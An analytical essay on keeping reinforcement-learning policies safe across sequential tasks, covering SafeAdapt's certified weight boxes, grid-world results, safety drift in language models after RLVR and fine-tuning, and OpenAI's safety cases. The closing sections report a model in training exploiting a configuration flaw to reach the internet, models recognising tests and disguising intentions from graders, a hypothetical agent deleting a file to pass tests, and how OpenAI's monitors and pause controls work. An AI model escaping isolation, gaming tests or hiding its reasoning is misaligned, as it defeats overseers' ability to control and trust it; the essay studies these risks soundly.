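The worst case combines the lowest logits of the safe actions (2.0 and 0.5) with the highest logit of the unsafe one (1.8). The safe actions then have a total probability of 0.60, which is below 2/3, so the check fails. But even in this case the first safe action has the highest logit, so every policy in the box is safe in this state. Multiplying all the logits by 10 keeps their order but raises the total probability of the safe actions to 0.88, so the check succeeds.

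Anisimov and colleagues use this kind of scaling, which they express as a temperature. Their settings specify the smallest value between 10 and 1,000 that satisfies the constraint. This makes sense only if the temperature multiplies the logits, but their formula divides by it. The scaling doesn't change which action a greedy agent takes.

Training on the downstream task uses PPO. After each gradient step, the algorithm clips the policy's parameters back into the box:

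θ ← clip(θ + η g, θ_source − α, θ_source + α),

where g is the gradient and η is the step size. The critic's parameters are free to change, and any other gradient-based algorithm could replace PPO.

The optimisation produces a series of boxes, and SafeAdapt uses the last one that passes the safety check. In experiments on images, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that earlier boxes often left more useful room for the next task, so choosing a different box might improve SafeAdapt's downstream performance.

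### The theorem

The theorem has four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, so the list of safety-critical states can be complete.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
- The source policy's safe total is above M/(M + 1) in every safety-critical state.
- When deployed, the agent always takes its most probable action.

If these hold and the interval calculation proves that the safe total stays above M/(M + 1) throughout the box, every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state.

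In any state on the list, the safe total is above M/(M + 1), which is at least k/(k + 1), where k is the number of safe actions in that state. The threshold result then shows that the greedy choice is safe. Clipping keeps the parameters in the box after every update, so the greedy choice in these states stays safe throughout downstream training.

Every action is safe in states not on the list. An agent that starts in a safe state of the source task therefore never enters an unsafe one, however long the episode lasts. By contrast, Cloete and colleagues' bound on violations grows with every step. SafeAdapt's guarantee also doesn't weaken over a series of downstream tasks, because the box stays centred on the original source policy.

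The second assumption fails in the sloped grid described earlier, where every move from square 4 ends in the hole. To use SafeAdapt there, an engineer would have to label the move from square 2 onto the slope as unsafe and leave squares 3 and 4 off the list. Choosing these labels amounts to computing a shield's winning region. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that future work derive the labels from a shield, which would extend the method to hazards several steps ahead.

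Meeting the third assumption usually takes extra training. Ordinary training may leave an agent acting poorly on hazardous squares that it rarely visits, and a single such square rules out the box. Anisimov and colleagues therefore trained their source policies further on the safety labels until they chose a safe action in every safety-critical state. Anyone certifying an existing policy would probably have to do the same. Once the greedy choice is safe everywhere, scaling up the logits enough will always lift the safe total above the threshold.

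### Results on two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if the agent falls into a hole. The holes are in different places in the source and downstream tasks. The agent's input includes its position and a task label.

In Poisoned Apple, a 5×5 grid contains safe apples worth 1 and poisoned apples worth −1. Eating a poisoned apple is unsafe but doesn't end the episode. The apples change between tasks, and there is no separate task label.

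The experiments compare unconstrained PPO, PPO with EWC, and SafeAdapt for training on the downstream task, all starting from a safe source policy. The results in the table are reported as averages over 10 random seeds and include an 8×8 Frozen Lake map labeled "diagonal".

| Environment | Method | Safety-critical states handled safely | Safe source episodes | Source reward | Downstream reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
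| Frozen Lake 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Diagonal 8×8 | Unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

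On the 4×4 Frozen Lake map, the unconstrained agents' score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of zero. This is consistent with every run getting exactly one of eight safety-critical squares wrong. That mistake made the source episode unsafe in nine out of ten runs. An agent can therefore act safely in most states and still almost always fail if the remaining state is on its path.

EWC's average of 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.06, is consistent with five runs with no mistakes and five with one each. So EWC seems to have preserved safety completely in about half the runs, but the method provides no way to establish this in advance.

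SafeAdapt's perfect safety scores follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the code works as intended. Its reward scores are more informative, because the theorem doesn't cover reward. In one of the ten runs on the 4×4 map, the agent avoided the holes in the source task but no longer reached the goal.

The source policy, which is at the centre of the box, reaches the goal in the source task. Anisimov and colleagues are therefore too cautious when they say that the box may contain no policy that reaches the goal in either task. Downstream training can still move away from the source policy. In a grid without random transitions, an engineer could keep the agent on its old path by also requiring the old action on every square of that path. The certificate would then preserve the source reward as well, but the box would probably be smaller. The paper doesn't test this added requirement.

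In Poisoned Apple, the source reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91 under SafeAdapt, although the agent stayed safe. The agent probably collected one safe apple instead of two. The box does not seem to be the cause, since unconstrained training gave the same reward. Even the unconstrained agents ate no poisoned apples in their source episodes. They chose unsafe actions only in states these episodes did not reach, so the certificate would matter only if the agent started somewhere else or something pushed it off its usual path.

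EWC's average source reward was slightly higher, at 1.02, but its average downstream reward was lower, at 0.86. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with EWC matching the other methods on both tasks in nine runs and leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged in the tenth. In that run, the agent would have earned the same rewards as the original source policy, 1.96 on the source task and −0.04 on the downstream task.

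Unconstrained training left about half the safety-critical squares unsafe on each of the three sizes of diagonal map. With EWC, the share of these squares handled safely rose from 0.67 on the 4×4 map to 0.79 on the 8×8 map, but the share of safe episodes fell from 0.30 to 0.12. Safe episodes may have fallen because a longer path passes more hazards.

SafeAdapt matched the other methods on the downstream task in the two smaller diagonal maps, but on the 8×8 map its success rate was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for both baselines. A mean of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.33 fits seven successes in eight runs, but not ten runs that each scored 0 or 1, so the difference is probably due to a single failed run. That failure may be a first sign that the box becomes too restrictive on larger problems, but it is too little evidence to establish a trend.

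### Simpler methods with the same labels

In the experiments, SafeAdapt preserved safety where two other methods failed, but neither of those methods used the safety labels during downstream training. The paper reports results for EWC at only one penalty strength, λ = 5,000. A stronger penalty might have kept more squares safe, possibly with worse performance on the downstream task.

A more demanding comparison would give another method the same information. For example, an engineer could keep training the policy on the labelled squares while it learned the downstream task, then check its greedy choice on each one. With eight squares, this check takes almost no time and is a complete proof for the policy checked. SafeAdapt's advantage is that no update can fail the check, which matters if training is expensive or the agent may have to return to the source task before training ends.

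On Frozen Lake, where the agent has a task label, a saved copy of the source policy would do better than SafeAdapt. The copy would keep the source reward at 1.00, compared with 0.90 for SafeAdapt on the 4×4 map, and a second network could adapt without restriction. The policy network has about 5,600 parameters, so the copy would take up about 22 kilobytes.

The one-step filter described earlier needs the same knowledge of which actions can lead to harm. On the 4×4 map, the filter could be a table of eight squares and their safe moves. It would also protect an agent that samples its actions.

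Poisoned Apple, which Anisimov and colleagues describe as the harder setting, has no task label, but the agent can usually identify the task from its observation. It sees the whole grid, including which apples are safe and which are poisoned, and the apples differ between the tasks. The observation is therefore usually enough, at least until the agent has removed the apples that differ. Neither environment tests the most difficult case, in which two tasks look identical but require different actions.

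### Limits of the certificate

The certificate covers only greedy action choices. In the example with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.8, a greedy agent is safe, but an agent that samples from the softmax probabilities takes the unsafe action 40% of the time. PPO explores by sampling, so an agent that returned to the source task for more training could fall into a hole even if every one of its policies had a valid certificate.

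SafeAdapt does not guarantee safety on the downstream task, either during training or afterwards. An agent learning the new Frozen Lake map may fall into holes many times. Even a final policy with a perfect reward may be unsafe on squares that its path doesn't reach.

This gap also affects longer sequences, which the experiments don't include. To also protect the downstream task, an engineer would compute a second box and keep training inside the intersection of the two, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do. But the second box can exist only if the adapted policy is safe in every hazardous state of the downstream task. If it isn't, the engineer might have to train it further on that task's labels without leaving the first box. If the two tasks look the same but share no safe action in some state, no policy is safe on both.

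Having to list every hazardous state is probably the greatest obstacle to using SafeAdapt outside grid worlds. In Poisoned Apple, a state includes the agent's position and which apples remain. A 5×5 grid with three apples has at most 200 states, while one with twenty apples has up to 26 million. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, a complete list is impossible unless engineers divide the states into a finite number of cells. A valid proof would then have to cover every point in each cell. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

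Deeper networks would make the problem harder because their interval bounds are looser. SafeAdapt's policies had only two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Anisimov and colleagues suggest probabilistic verification for problems where a deterministic proof is too conservative.

The safety labels can also go out of date. *Who Improves the Robot* recommends reassessing them against the current dynamics and sensors. If a new hole opens in the source task, the old certificate doesn't cover it, even if the policy is still inside the box. An engineer could add the new labels and recalculate the bounds for the same box. If this check failed, the policy would need a smaller box or more training.

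### How new the certificate is

Anisimov and colleagues claim the first formal guarantee and, more narrowly, the first parameter-space certificate of this kind. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but the main components already existed, and an earlier method is very similar.

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) also certifies a box of policy weights. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian doesn't rule out any weights, so the network typically has some chance of producing an unsafe action. The method finds a box of weights that are all safe and rejects any draw outside it. The box has the same half-width for every weight, whereas SafeAdapt's half-widths can differ.

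Their proof depends on a set of states with three properties: it contains every starting state, it contains no unsafe state, and the system can't leave it under any policy in the box. A second neural network learns to recognise such a set. A verifier then looks for counterexamples, and the network trains on them until none remain. The agent can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. The method works for continuous states, which SafeAdapt can't yet handle.

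Lechner and colleagues also propose using the box during reinforcement learning. After each gradient update, the algorithm moves the centre of the weight distribution back into the box, so the improved policy stays safe. SafeAdapt's clipping is essentially the same step.

They apply the method to a single task and don't discuss forgetting. But the safety of the box depends on how the source system behaves, not on the reward or on where later training happens. If an agent trained on a different task without leaving the box, its policy would still be safe on the source task. A certificate for source-task safety therefore follows almost immediately from the 2021 method. Anisimov and colleagues cite other work on certified weight regions for policies, but not the 2021 paper.

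SafeAdapt still differs from the method of Lechner and colleagues in two important ways. It needs only labels for unsafe actions, while theirs needs equations describing how the system moves. Anisimov and colleagues also explicitly pose the problem of adapting to another task, and they measure how much performance remains on both. Their claim to be first is reasonable for that problem, but not for the idea of certifying a region of policy weights and keeping training inside it.

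*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses a related idea for safe exploration on one task. It avoids verifying a neural network by repeatedly projecting the policy onto a class of symbolic policies that are easier to check. When the symbolic policy is linear, the procedure computes a small box of safe parameters around its current parameters, takes a gradient step, moves the result back into the box and computes a new box around the new parameters.

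Recomputing the box this way could help SafeAdapt on larger problems. When training reached the edge of the first box, an engineer could use the same labels to certify a new box around the current policy. Every policy along the way would still have a deterministic certificate, but the parameters could move much further from the source policy. However, this would take more computation, and no single region would cover all later updates in advance.

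As of early October 2026, no replication or larger test of SafeAdapt seems to have appeared. The closest later work is *SteinGate* (2026), which tests whether a policy is safe enough before choosing how to update it. The test takes the risk under a safe reference distribution of costs and adds a penalty for how far the current policy's costs depart from that distribution. A theorem gives conditions under which the risk after the update stays within a set budget with high probability. Like CPO's theorem, it applies to the task the agent is currently training on, not to earlier tasks.

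## Language models: reinforcement learning after safety training

Developers of language models also train one policy on several tasks in turn. After training on a large body of text, a model usually learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning to do mathematics, write programs or use tools such as a web browser. Here, the source task is responding safely to harmful requests, and the downstream task is solving problems. The policy π(y | x) gives the probability of response y to prompt x.

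A prompt usually shows whether the user wants help with algebra or with a crime, so the model rarely faces two tasks that look identical but need different answers. But the same weights produce both answers, so training on algebra can still change how the model responds to requests for help with a crime.

### The divergence penalty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the usual objective as

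average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The KL divergence between the two models is zero only if they give every response the same probability. The behaviour-cloning loss in experience replay is the same divergence with the old and new policies swapped.

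Like the EWC penalty, this one sets no hard limit on change. For each training prompt, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the best policy at β = 2.5 solves it 60% of the time. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.001 for their larger model, which makes the best policy practically never wrong. A penalty this weak does little to restrain training, though real training may still stop well short of this optimum.

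### What a hard limit would prove

Suppose a developer instead rejected every update that took the divergence on a prompt above a fixed limit. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the change in the probability of any class of responses A, such as all harmful ones:

|π(A | x) − π_ref(A | x)| ≤ √(KL/2).

If the old model rarely gives harmful responses, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. Classifying each response only as harmful or harmless can't increase the divergence between the old and new models, so the bound is the highest rate of harmful responses from the new model that keeps this two-category divergence within the limit.

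| KL limit | Largest change by Pinsker's inequality | Highest new rate if the old rate was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.17% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |

At a KL divergence of 2, Pinsker's inequality does not rule out any change, and the direct calculation allows harmful responses to become up to 390 times as frequent as before.

These figures are for the divergence of a whole response, which is the sum of the average divergences at each token (the word or part of a word that the model produces in one step). A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over a 500-token response. To stay within 0.02 for the same response, the average per token would have to be at most 0.00004.

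A limit that tight on the new task's prompts would prevent most learning. Raising the success rate on a problem from 40% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 0.33, while a limit of 0.02 allows a gain of only about 10 percentage points. The inequality also applies to each prompt separately, so a limit on maths prompts doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests, even if its answers to every maths problem stay exactly the same.

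It would make more sense to put the tight limit on harmful requests, where the developer doesn't want the model to change anyway. The proof would then cover only the requests on which the developer enforced the limit. The limit would also have to apply to each request, because an average divergence of 0.02 over 1,000 requests allows ten of them to have a divergence of 2. The policy-ratio bound of Cloete and colleagues needs no list of prompts because their method corrects the policy at run time, but the bound would usually be useless over hundreds of tokens.

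### A theorem about safety drift

Cho and colleagues prove a result about the penalty itself. They assume that a model first picks a reasoning path r, which determines its chance of success g(r) and its chance of a safe answer s(r). At the optimum of the penalised objective, the probability of a safe answer to a given prompt changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / (average of w), with w = e^(g/β),

where the covariance and the average are under the reference model. If success and safety are statistically independent on that prompt, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

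The two are not always independent. Suppose a programming agent can pass its tests only by deleting a file it should have left alone, and the reference model deletes it 10% of the time. With a small β, the best policy deletes it almost always. The paper offers a fallback bound for such cases, the square root of the χ² divergence. But χ² is never smaller than KL, so this bound is always weaker than Pinsker's. In the example it is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

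The theorem also does not cover prompts outside the training set. The objective is an average over training prompts, so if these are all maths problems, the model's answers to harmful requests have no effect on it. A developer could add harmful requests to the training set with a reward of zero for every answer, and the optimum would then keep the reference model's behaviour on them exactly. But the proof would still assume that training reaches the optimum, and Cho and colleagues stopped their own training early.

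### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on four new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot policy on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

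Scores on six benchmarks of older abilities, including general knowledge and programming, stayed nearly unchanged as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest in the maths experiment, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model produces, so it mostly shifts probability among responses that were already fairly likely. Answers from another source may be very unlikely under the old model, so learning them can require a much larger change.

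"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" found that the divergence from the old model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In a small experiment, a network learned to classify digits as odd or even, and its forgetting was measured on pictures of clothing. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment and 71% in the language models. The network forgot even less when it was trained by supervision on the labels that kept divergence lowest than when it was trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

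Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RLVR across several tasks and models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen reasoning models lost a negligible amount of instruction-following ability after further reinforcement learning.

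The explanation based on divergence is less certain. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adapted the same 3-billion-parameter model to science questions and found that the divergence of its outputs did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's circuits (groups of components that each carry out a particular computation), but the model learned the new task more slowly.

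There is also evidence that reinforcement learning causes forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced older abilities. It cites another in which models forgot solutions they had previously produced, both with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning.

The main weakness of *RL's Razor* as evidence on source-task safety is that none of its six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model could keep its general knowledge but stop refusing such requests.

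### Refusals after harmless training

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures safety as the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, which is close to zero after safety training. It cites earlier experiments in which this share typically rose sharply after harmless fine-tuning, and about 100 training examples were sometimes enough to cause most of the increase. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that harmless reasoning training also makes models less safe, and cites several studies in which reasoning models without specific safety training were less safe than the models they came from.

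Cho and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They gave models 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, before and after training on maths or code, and used an automated classifier to identify harmful answers. On average, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points. They conclude that RLVR can maintain or improve safety.

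Their results for individual models are less reassuring. Weighting the five datasets by size gives these rates:

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
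| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, maths (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement in safety under RLVR comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts, so it had little safe behaviour to lose. The other four models all became somewhat less safe, including all three that started from instruction-tuned models. Those three are the relevant cases for whether safety survives later training.

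Some of these increases are small enough to be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's probably isn't. On the largest dataset, its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about one percentage point. RLVR still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model. But other groups had trained the two supervised models on their own data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

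Replay is one countermeasure. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built by further training Nemotron 3 Super, an open model. The report warns that such training can compromise safety, and the developers mixed in some of the original training data and answers generated by the unmodified model. They could reuse the original data because it was public. As with robots, replay does not prove that the model remains safe.

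### Why nobody can list the dangerous prompts

SafeAdapt's proof requires a list of every safety-critical state and its safe actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and real conversations can run to many thousands of tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the set of earlier tasks for such models as "vast or even unbounded", so they looked for a measure that requires only the new task.

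No simple rule can label prompts as safe or unsafe, as one does for states in Frozen Lake. Such a rule might have made the number of prompts manageable. A single token is rarely dangerous by itself, and the same paragraph about drug doses can help a nurse or a poisoner. A harmful plan can also be spread over several requests that each look innocent. When a model uses tools, the danger may depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a file has a backup.

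Researchers use other models to judge whether answers are harmful, and their results can conflict. In experiments by Cho and colleagues with hate-speech prompts, a classifier labeled 5.6% of OpenThinker's answers harmful, compared with 6.7% for its starting model. A second judge, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 4, gave OpenThinker a higher average than the starting model, 0.90 compared with 0.54. A safety proof that relied on either judge would be subject to that judge's errors.

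Sending every harmful request to a saved copy of the safety-trained model would preserve its behaviour, but a detector would have to recognise those requests, and the detector would face the same problem. The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not yet cover a language model's own weights.

A test on a sample can still support a statistical bound. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,418 independently drawn requests, its rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. For a service that receives a million such requests a day, this allows up to about 2,000 harmful answers daily. The bound fails if users find new kinds of request, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

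### Evaluation, monitoring and safety cases

Without a proof, developers rely on several weaker kinds of evidence. Some developers now want to organise this evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries.

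In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

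Some of the proposals address how reinforcement learning can reward unsafe behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, the case where success and safety are not independent. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and hide models' written reasoning from automated graders so that the models don't learn to disguise their intentions.

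Under other proposals, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The proposals also say developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example as training data or grades for another model. This matters for sequential training because a fault could otherwise pass from one model to the next.

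In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Results from smaller runs are useful, but they don't prove that a larger run will preserve the same behaviour.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike with a shield, harmful activity could continue for an hour under these targets. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

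OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. During research, OpenAI depends heavily on isolating models from the internet because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". That isolation failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

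OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its evidence. One, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence.
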